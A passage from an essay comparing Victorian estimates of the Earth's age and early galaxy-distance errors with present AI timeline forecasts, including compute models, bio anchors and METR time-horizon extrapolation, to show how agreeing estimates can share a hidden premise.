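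Some of the agreement was only apparent. In the 1870s Newcomb and the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait both arrived at about 10 million years. Tait relied on the cooling of the Earth and thought the Sun could have shone for 100 million years. Newcomb relied on the Sun and thought the Earth's crust might have become solid a billion years ago. Each considered the other's main argument weak, yet for two decades other writers took the match as proof that both methods worked. Popular accounts also misread George Darwin's theory of the Moon's origin, which gave the Moon a *minimum* age of 54 million years. They cited it as evidence that the Earth was less than 100 million years old.

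In 1893 the American geologist Warren Upham reviewed geological estimates of the Earth's age and found their "somewhat good agreement among themselves" convincing, especially because they fell within Kelvin's limit. But some of the people who made these estimates had already adjusted them to fit that limit.

A few people disagreed with the prevailing estimates. W. J. McGee, also writing in 1893, allowed generously for error and put the Earth's age at 6 billion years, with limits of 10 million and 5 trillion. A range that wide has little practical use, but it included the correct age and reflected the limits of the sediment evidence more fairly than the narrower estimates did.

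### Perry's objection

Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, explains very little of his error about the Earth. It is still the usual explanation, and Burchfield also writes that the discovery of radioactivity destroyed the basis of the calculation. Both of Kelvin's heat arguments assumed that no unknown source of energy existed, which was false for both the Sun and the Earth. That assumption does explain his error about the Sun, because nuclear fusion supplies far more energy than gravity could.

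England and colleagues show that allowing for radioactive heat would make Kelvin's Earth only about 5 percent older, raising his estimate from 98 million years to 103 million. Radioactive decay produces about half of the heat now leaving the Earth, but it does so throughout the mantle, the layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick beneath the crust. In Kelvin's model, conduction could draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years. That layer is about 5 percent of the mantle by volume, so it would supply about 5 percent of the radioactive heat, or 2.5 percent of all the heat reaching the surface. Because the age depends on the square of the temperature gradient, a 2.5 percent correction to the gradient changes the age by about 5 percent.

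The important assumption was that the Earth's interior is rigid. John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, challenged it in *Nature* in 1895. He thought it hopeless to look for an error in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions instead. If heat moves more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the interior can keep supplying heat to the crust, and the temperature gradient there stays steep for much longer. Making the interior ten times as conductive as the crust multiplied Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age by 56, to more than 5 billion years.

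Perry also suggested a way for this to happen. Deep rock might flow very slowly, carrying heat with it, as hot water does when it rises in a pan. Suppose that this mixing, called convection, keeps the whole interior at one temperature T beneath a solid lid of thickness L. The gradient in the lid is then T/L, and it falls only as fast as the entire interior cools. For a planet of radius R,

dT/dt = −3kT/(RL)

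where 3/R is the ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume. With a lid of 50 kilometres and Kelvin's value for k, the temperature takes RL/(3k), or about 2.9 billion years, to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. From Kelvin's 7,000 °F, the gradient would take about 2.2 billion years to fall to the one that he used. England and colleagues likewise find that Perry's model fits any age up to 2 or 3 billion years, and modern computer calculations of convection bear out his reasoning.

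Perry argued that Kelvin had no right to set a limit on the Earth's age if reasonable assumptions could give a much greater one. He did not claim to know that the interior was fluid. Kelvin replied that the upper limit from underground heat alone might be 4 billion years instead of 400 million, but that the Sun's age still limited the Earth's to a few tens of millions. He had conceded that an almost correct answer was possible, then returned to a wrong one because a second method, with an unrelated fault, supported it.

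Kelvin also had experimental evidence against one of Perry's suggestions, that rock might conduct heat better as it gets hotter. Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* gives his reply, which cited measurements in which basalt and marble hardly changed and quartz conducted 19 percent less for each rise of 100 °C. But these experiments were beside the point because they had no bearing on moving rock.

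The sediment and salt methods needed no assumption about energy or a rigid Earth, but both assumed that present rates are a fair average for the past. According to Burchfield, geologists allowed that the Earth might once have been more active than now, but did not consider that it might have been less active. The salt method also assumed that nearly all the sodium stays in the water. But sodium leaves the sea in salt beds, sediment and altered rock on the sea floor, so Joly's division gives roughly how long sodium stays in the ocean. Osmond Fisher pointed out at the time that very old sediments contain about as much sodium as recent ones, which suggested that the sea had been salty for a long while, but Joly conceded little.

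So no single premise accounts for all four errors. Even a false premise that two methods share may not explain both of their errors, because correcting it may leave one of the answers almost unchanged, as adding radioactive heat does with Kelvin's. Checking this requires replacing the premise and redoing the calculation.

The right answer came from radioactive dating, which required no figures for heat flow, erosion or salt. Physicists measured how far the radioactive elements in minerals had decayed, and soon got much greater ages. Many geologists resisted these at first. *The Age of the Ocean* mentions the high figures from radioactivity but prefers the salt method as more tangible, and adds that the question will remain open until all the methods converge. Waiting for convergence meant giving weight to each of the older methods, although they were wrong.

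### One calibration for the distances of galaxies

Astronomers made a mistake that was closer to a pure common-cause error. Cepheids are stars that brighten and dim in a regular cycle, and in 1912 Henrietta Leavitt showed that those with longer cycles give out more light. Astronomers can therefore work out a Cepheid's true brightness from its cycle, then find its distance by comparing that with how bright it looks. But they must first establish the true brightness of a few Cepheids in another way.

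In the 1920s Edwin Hubble used Cepheid variable stars to estimate that the Andromeda galaxy was about 900,000 light years away. For galaxies too distant for him to see Cepheids, he estimated distance from the brightness of their brightest stars or of the whole galaxy, and calibrated both methods against galaxies whose distances he knew from Cepheids. An error in the Cepheid calibration would therefore affect all three methods, even if their results agreed.

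Walter Baade announced such an error in 1952. Astronomers had treated two kinds of Cepheids as one, and the kind that Hubble saw in other galaxies is about four times as bright as the calibration implied. Because apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, a star four times as bright looks the same from twice as far away. The accepted distances of galaxies therefore roughly doubled.

Baade noticed the mistake because a different type of variable star in Andromeda should have been visible through the new 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain if the accepted distance was right, and it wasn't. Measuring more Cepheids would not have exposed the mistake. There had also been an earlier warning, because dividing the old distances of galaxies by the speeds at which they are moving away gave a universe about 2 billion years old, younger than the oldest rocks on Earth. Even the doubled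 distances were too short. Astronomers now put Andromeda about 2.5 million light years away.

### Clock speeds and transistor counts

Both of these cases are about quantities that already existed, but a forecast for processor chips failed because a trend stopped. A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs through each second. Between 1995 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest processors rose from 200 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. In 2001 the semiconductor industry's roadmap forecast more than 11 gigahertz by 2010, but most processors on sale in 2010 ran at less than 4 gigahertz.

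Heat was the obstacle. The power that a chip uses in switching is roughly

P = CV²f

where C is the electrical capacitance that it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors had also run at lower voltages, so manufacturers could raise f without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they could no longer lower V much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Any further rise in f then meant more heat.

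Transistors nevertheless kept shrinking. An Intel Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million of them, and the company's six-core processors of 2010 had 1.17 billion, so the number was still doubling about every two years. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Programs that must carry out their steps one after another gained speed much more slowly than before, but work that divides well among many processors, such as training an AI model, continued to benefit.

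In 2003, the trends in clock speed and transistor count would have seemed to confirm each other, since shrinking transistors had driven both. Despite this shared cause, clock speeds stopped rising before transistor counts did. Forecasts of computer performance based on clock speed failed, while those based on transistor counts fared much better.

### How far the comparison reaches

AI forecasters have one advantage over Kelvin. Nobody in 1862 could observe whether deep rock moves, but researchers can measure the growth of computing power for AI, as Epoch AI does. A forecaster who sees that growth slow down can revise the date, and chip makers did much the same when clock speeds stalled. However, forecasters can detect a break in the trend only after it has begun, and a forecast for 2035 depends on years that nobody has observed yet.

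Some premises are also easier to track than others, such as those about chip sales and the size of training runs, which leave records. It is harder to tell whether longer time horizons on software tasks mean equal progress towards AGI, and the Cepheids are the closer parallel here. A mistaken conversion from test results to real work could shift every forecast that used it, and the error would not show up in the test results.

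AI forecasters often say openly that they assume continued growth, but similar openness did not keep the Victorians from error. Tait acknowledged that Kelvin's results depended on science already knowing all the physical laws involved, and saw no reason to doubt that it did. Burchfield describes how later summaries repeated the numbers and left out the assumptions. People can do the same to an AGI forecast by quoting its median year without its conditions.

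AI forecasters could also defer to accepted views, as the geologists deferred to Kelvin. A compute model has uncertain inputs, and its builder may settle on values that give a date other people would find reasonable. That would be harder to spot than dividing by ten. The history of geology is a reason to ask whether AI forecasters chose their inputs before or after seeing the result, though it isn't evidence that they have adjusted them to fit.

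The Victorian ages and the early galaxy distances were all too small, whereas a break in AI trends could make forecasts wrong in either direction. These cases also can't establish how often agreement misleads, because writers pick them for being failures. Agreeing estimates have often been right. By 1913, Jean Perrin could list about a dozen ways to calculate the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance, and their rough agreement persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to collect sets of agreeing estimates without knowing how they turned out, then count how many were wrong.

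## Models that forecast from computing power

Compute models, like Kelvin's calculation, turn a few physical quantities into a date. Their builders publish the quantities, so anyone can change one and see how much the date changes. Several people have done this with the best-known models, and their results show how much each forecast depends on continued growth.

### Requirement, path and crossing point

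A modeller begins with the requirement, R, which is the effective compute needed to train a system that reaches the milestone. Nobody knows this figure, so the modeller gives a probability distribution over it. The next step is to project the path, which is the effective compute available for the largest training run in each year t:

E(t) = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

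The milestone arrives when E(t) reaches R. The probability that it has arrived by year t is the share of R's distribution below E(t).

If growth is steady, the wait in years is

D / g

where D is the distance from today's effective compute to the requirement, in orders of magnitude, and g is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. Six orders of magnitude take six years at one a year and twelve years at half that rate. Raising the requirement by one order of magnitude adds 1/g years, however distant the milestone is. Lowering g stretches the whole wait, so it delays distant milestones by more years than near ones.

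The input and algorithm premises determine the projected path of effective compute. The requirement depends on the returns premise, because the forecast date is right only if a system trained with that much effective compute has the predicted ability. Sarma and colleagues note that models based on the brain assume this without demonstrating it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI with that year's algorithms. It uses six comparisons with biology, called anchors, which *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* summarizes. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computation that evolution performed from the first animals with neurons to humans.

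Three more anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how much computation the network needs to learn from each piece of data, which is little if it learns by predicting the next word but far more if it must finish a long task before it gets feedback. The genome anchor bases the network's size on the human genome. Cotra weighted the six anchors and combined them into a distribution that runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

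*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that spending, hardware prices and algorithms in this model all follow logistic curves, which are exponential at first and then level off. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys about a million times as much as in 2020. Spending on a single training run can reach 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, after which it grows only as fast as the economy. Better algorithms can cut the compute required by a factor of 10 to 100,000, depending on the anchor.

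Even before the curves level off, Cotra's forecast assumes slower growth than in recent years. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every 2.5 years after that. Combined with the falling price of computation, this makes training compute grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on recent growth continuing, and a slowdown to Cotra's rates would not by itself make its dates too early.

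With these inputs, the model gave a 46 percent chance that enough compute would be available by 2050. Cotra's own median was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

### The same anchors with different inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, made predictions about catastrophic risks. Some questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model and kept Cotra's computing requirement unchanged.

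| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance of enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 |

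The new inputs moved the median by about 40 years from Cotra's original date. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. Spending growth made the largest difference. The effect depended on how much computing power was assumed to be required, since a slowdown can do little to delay reaching a requirement that is already close. Hadshar notes that low requirements remain compatible with very early dates even on the slower path.

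The comparison is rough because only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question, and the one about algorithms concerned image recognition. The superforecasters probably would not have accepted the rest of the model either. With their inputs, the model gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Their median answer in a separate survey was under 4 percent, although that survey question defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15 percent economic growth.

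By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates for the largest training run already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with later data. Crox also examined Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data.

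Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap in orders of magnitude, because they improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra had assumed. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress would be slower for transformative AI, but progress at the frontier was faster. She also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date for AGI moved from the early 2040s to 2030.

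By contrast, Astral Codex Ten reports that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. The dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that averaging several guesses helps only if the process that produced them is sound. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor took place in nematode worms. The critic considers that computation irrelevant to how humans evolved, and its inclusion a reason to distrust the other anchors too. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the cancellation may well have been luck.

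The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. Astral Codex Ten answers that this was one of many background assumptions, and that the model usefully calculated what followed from it. Both points can be right, because the model shows what date follows if certain growth rates hold, and that date is only as reliable as those rates.

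Cotra's published probabilities also left out most of the uncertainty about those rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra used a distribution for the requirement but single numbers for the inputs to the path. The critic wanted a wider and later forecast, partly because the price of computation had recently been halving only every three or four years. A commenter replied that more uncertainty should also raise the chance of AGI by 2030, which Cotra's inputs put at only about 8 percent. Epoch AI's current estimate for AI chips is that the price halves about every 1.7 years, so Cotra's path has so far had prices falling too slowly.

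### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a compute model that gets the requirement from a scaling law instead of from biology. The law, which other researchers had fitted to language models, is

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D is the amount of training data. Here E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data, and as they shrink, it takes a judge longer to tell the model's writing from a human expert's.

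Epoch AI treated AI as transformative once it could write something like a scientific paper that a human judge could not reliably tell from a real one. A typical paper is about 5,600 tokens (words or parts of words) long. People are worse at telling the two apart than a perfect statistical judge, and Epoch AI's central guess was that they need about 53 times as much text. To fool a person for the length of a paper, a model would therefore have to fool a perfect judge for only about 106 tokens. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reduce the model's error enough to do this.

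Epoch AI regarded the result as a soft upper limit, since developers might find a way to automate research that takes less computing power than imitating researchers' writing. It therefore moved the estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training runs at the time, so that a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30. It called its inputs "highly speculative", and it got the factor of 53 by polling its own staff.

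This path levels off too. The simulation applies a cap of the form

capped value = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

where v is what the trend alone would give and l is the limit. When v is a tenth of l, the cap removes only about 5 percent. When v equals l, the capped value is 63 percent of the limit, and after that it creeps towards l. For spending, l is a share of the world's economic output, with a central value of about 0.14 percent, or roughly $165 billion in 2023. Algorithms have a similar limit, typically about five orders of magnitude of total improvement. Gains from specialized chip designs stop at 250-fold.

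Epoch AI drew the limits and growth rates at random for each run of its simulation, which Cotra did not do. The median date was 2029, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 2025 to 2084. In 9 percent of runs, effective compute still fell short of the requirement in 2100. The forecast therefore included the possibility of a slowdown, although the median depended on fast growth continuing through the 2020s. Epoch AI presented the result as an extrapolation of current trends, not as its researchers' overall view.

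Other models calculate growth from its causes instead of extending past rates. *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, links investment to effective compute, effective compute to the automation of work, and the resulting economic growth back to investment. In the model, disappointing returns from AI could therefore slow later growth in computing power. But both GATE and Davidson's model take their requirement from Cotra's method, so they are not an independent check on it.

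### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on the measured performance of current AI systems, which its builders considered a better guide than the brain. In the first version, from December 2025, they extended METR's time horizons to the length of task at which AI could replace a company's programmers, then estimated the effective compute needed to reach that point.

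In the model, growth in computing power and the research workforce slows because chips, investment, energy and recruitment all have limits. Compared with the same team's earlier model for *AI 2027*, this slower growth delays the "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat beyond the automated coder, by about a year. But AI also automates a growing share of AI research in the model, which speeds up the improvement of algorithms. In most simulations, software contributes more to progress towards AGI than computing power does. An error in the algorithm premise could therefore distort the forecast more than an error in the input premise, though the two are connected because researchers need computers for their experiments.

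The date also depends heavily on how time horizons respond to effective compute. The builders expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doubling instead and kept his other settings, including the growth of computing power, the model's forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

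### Three anchors on one path

One of the two methods that Lifland and colleagues added in August 2026 sets the requirement from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 has been growing roughly exponentially, and a simple version of the method just extends that trend. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess over 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

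log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings
4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The starting uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The AI Futures Project extends that relationship and guesses what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

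With Kokotajlo's settings, forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The group called this "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts", but stressed that it was still very uncertain. Kokotajlo described the three answers as independent and became slightly more confident because they agreed.

The three dates are only partly independent. In the full model, each method sets the level of effective compute at which AI can do all of a company's coding. The model then calculates when effective compute will reach that level, using the same projections of computing power and research labour and the same equations for progress in algorithms for each method. Growth in effective compute may differ slightly between methods, because the choice of method affects how soon AI starts to speed up research. But the group had not updated the projections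 since December 2025, and any error in them would move all three dates in the same direction.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that three anchors put the automated coder 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6 orders of magnitude away. The wait, in years, is then:

| Growth in effective compute | Anchor at 3.0 | Anchor at 3.3 | Anchor at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude a year | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
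| Half an order of magnitude a year | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| One in the first year, then half a year | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Two orders of magnitude a year | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Growth stops after 2.5 orders of magnitude | Never | Never | Never |

Halving the growth rate doubles the wait under every anchor, but the anchors still roughly agree, with the longest wait 20 percent longer than the shortest. If growth stops early, the milestone never arrives under any of them. Because the anchors agree in each case, their agreement can't show which row is right. If algorithmic progress depends on computing power, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, a slowdown in chips alone could halve the growth of effective compute.

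For all the real anchors, forecasters observe how quickly time horizons, uplift and revenue are rising, then use the present growth of effective compute to convert those rates into a compute requirement. Suppose an anchor implies a wait of three years at the present pace. If effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year, the requirement is three orders of magnitude away. If it is growing by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, the requirement is 2.4 orders of magnitude away, and the wait is still three years. A mistake about the present rate therefore has little effect on the forecast date, but a later change in the rate would shift it. In Cotra's model, by contrast, the requirement came from biology, so underestimating the current rate made the date too late.

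The agreement does test the requirement. If METR's tasks badly misrepresented programming work, uplift and revenue would probably have pointed to a different level of effective compute, since they depend on what engineers and customers get from AI in practice. The agreement is thus some evidence for the measurement premise. It also guards against a bad guess about the time horizon at which AI could replace programmers, which the group considers unclear and perhaps infinite.

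This evidence is limited too, because Anthropic's survey may overstate uplift, and revenue depends on prices and the supply of computing power as well as on AI's ability. A reader of the update objected that speeding up human programmers doesn't necessarily show that AI can work without them. The model's builders partly assumed an answer to this objection by choosing a curve on which AI eventually masters every coding task. They also chose the settings for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings.

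Kokotajlo counted a fourth comparison as further convergence. He judged that events were moving at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60 percent would put it in early 2028. This calculation doesn't use the effective-compute path, but it stretches the timeline of a scenario he helped write and assumes that the relative pace will stay the same.

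The model builders' judgements differ more than the methods seem to. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median arrival dates for the automated coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their 90th percentiles ran from 2030 to 2070. Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance of arrival by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent, partly to allow for unknown problems.

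METR, which is outside the group, also tested the AI Futures Model. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) removes much of the model's detail and finds its conclusions fairly robust to the simplification. Levins proposed this kind of test, but METR's forecast also assumes that computing power and algorithms will keep improving at current rates. METR says its main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks.

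The AI Futures forecasts also exclude slowdowns imposed by governments. Since August, the group has made them conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't include an estimate of how likely governments are to hold it back. Users can still explore the effects of such a policy, because the August version of the model simulates the leading company's training run and lets them reduce the computing power available for it.

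## Extrapolating benchmarks and task length

A compute model includes a growth rate for computing power, so its users can lower the rate and see how much the forecast date moves. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI performance can't do this, because their graph plots performance only against time.

The most influential graph of this kind is METR's plot of models' time horizons against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the graph gave many people their first reason to believe AI will matter a great deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit the trend has flaws but consider it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

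### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose to measure task length because AI agents (models that act through software tools) seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also reports that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then makes six attempts at each task, and a program marks the results. To these results METR fits a logistic curve,

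ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the AI's probability of completing a task that takes people a time t. The constant a is higher for more capable AIs, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 percent the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(a/b)

When p is 80 percent, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is 0.6, for example, it is about a fifth as long.

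Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate time horizons, only to plot them, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date, but the exponential fitted much better. It did not use an S-shaped curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data would then give very different ceilings. For the same reason, a good exponential fit can't show that growth won't level off.

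The human times are less reliable than they appear in the plot. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take them eight hours or more.

These gaps affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler repeated METR's calculations, including the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in all of the checks.

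Multiplying every human time by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months it would shift a forecast by about eight months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope. One such error would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more able people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

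A doubling of the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. That growth spans the easier range, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ability.

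### Which years to extrapolate

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and correcting many others, and then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The estimated long-run rate stayed the same, although METR had to keep its old figures for the three earliest models. The estimated rates for recent years increased.

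| Start of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revision reduced METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. But growth since 2024 is faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks.

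A forecast depends more on which years are used to measure the trend than on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has a revised time horizon of 5.3 hours, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. AI would reach a month in mid-2028 if the horizon keeps doubling at the rate since 2019, in September 2027 at the rate since 2023, and in February 2027 at the rate since 2024.

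The plot can't show which of these rates will continue, so a forecaster needs some idea of why growth sped up. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers now use it heavily to train reasoning models, but it started small, so they could increase it very quickly at first. If that is why horizons grew faster, growth could slow once this training takes up a large share of developers' computing power. A forecast based on this reasoning depends on assumptions about compute, even though extrapolating the trend seemed not to require any.

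### The shortage of long tasks

METR can measure an AI's time horizon accurately only if its tasks include many that the AI sometimes fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. By then, the best models succeeded at most of these tasks.

The intervals widened as a result. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95 percent interval ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023. Of 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

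In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the plot and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update includes tasks that would take people far longer, but Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities are getting harder to measure even as those capabilities improve rapidly.

Longer tasks may not solve the problem. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the horizon to pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubts that time horizons still make sense at such lengths. A team can divide up a year-long software project, and usually should, but it can't usefully divide up the fixing of one bug. METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks, an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able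 to keep making progress on a project of any size.

Cotra thinks splitting long projects into short tasks probably won't fully work, since breaking a six-month project into clean pieces might itself be a two-month task. The uncertainty is still a problem for forecasters, many of whom set their milestones at task lengths of months or years.

### Epoch AI's composite index

A composite index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their method is the basis of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It treats each score as

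score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50 percent. Many models have taken several benchmarks, and these overlaps fix the position of an old, easy test relative to a new, hard one.

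On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 at its launch in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend to October 2028 gives a score of about 4.4, which would take two more advances as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The units have no natural meaning, so Ho and colleagues also converted them into METR's time horizons:

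horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's revised figure of 3.6 hours. It converts a gain of 0.55 units a year into a doubling of the horizon about every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023. The formula accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

This is some evidence that METR's trend is not a quirk of its software tasks, since the index also includes tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The 85 percent figure makes that evidence look stronger than it is, because newer models tend to do better on almost every test, and any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly. Ho and colleagues checked their formula on models they had left out when fitting it, but they chose those models at random, so the check doesn't show that the formula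 will hold for later models.

Despite the agreement, the forecasts could still be wrong if compute slows, because that could slow both the index and the horizon. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast does not account for what drives the trend.

### Adding compute to the trend

In November 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker put the missing driver into the extrapolation. Their model, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, starts from the equation

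Y = F(AC)

where Y is the 50 percent time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier for better algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a horizon. Let g with a subscript stand for the proportional growth rate of a quantity. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same.

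The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, concerns the growth of A:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

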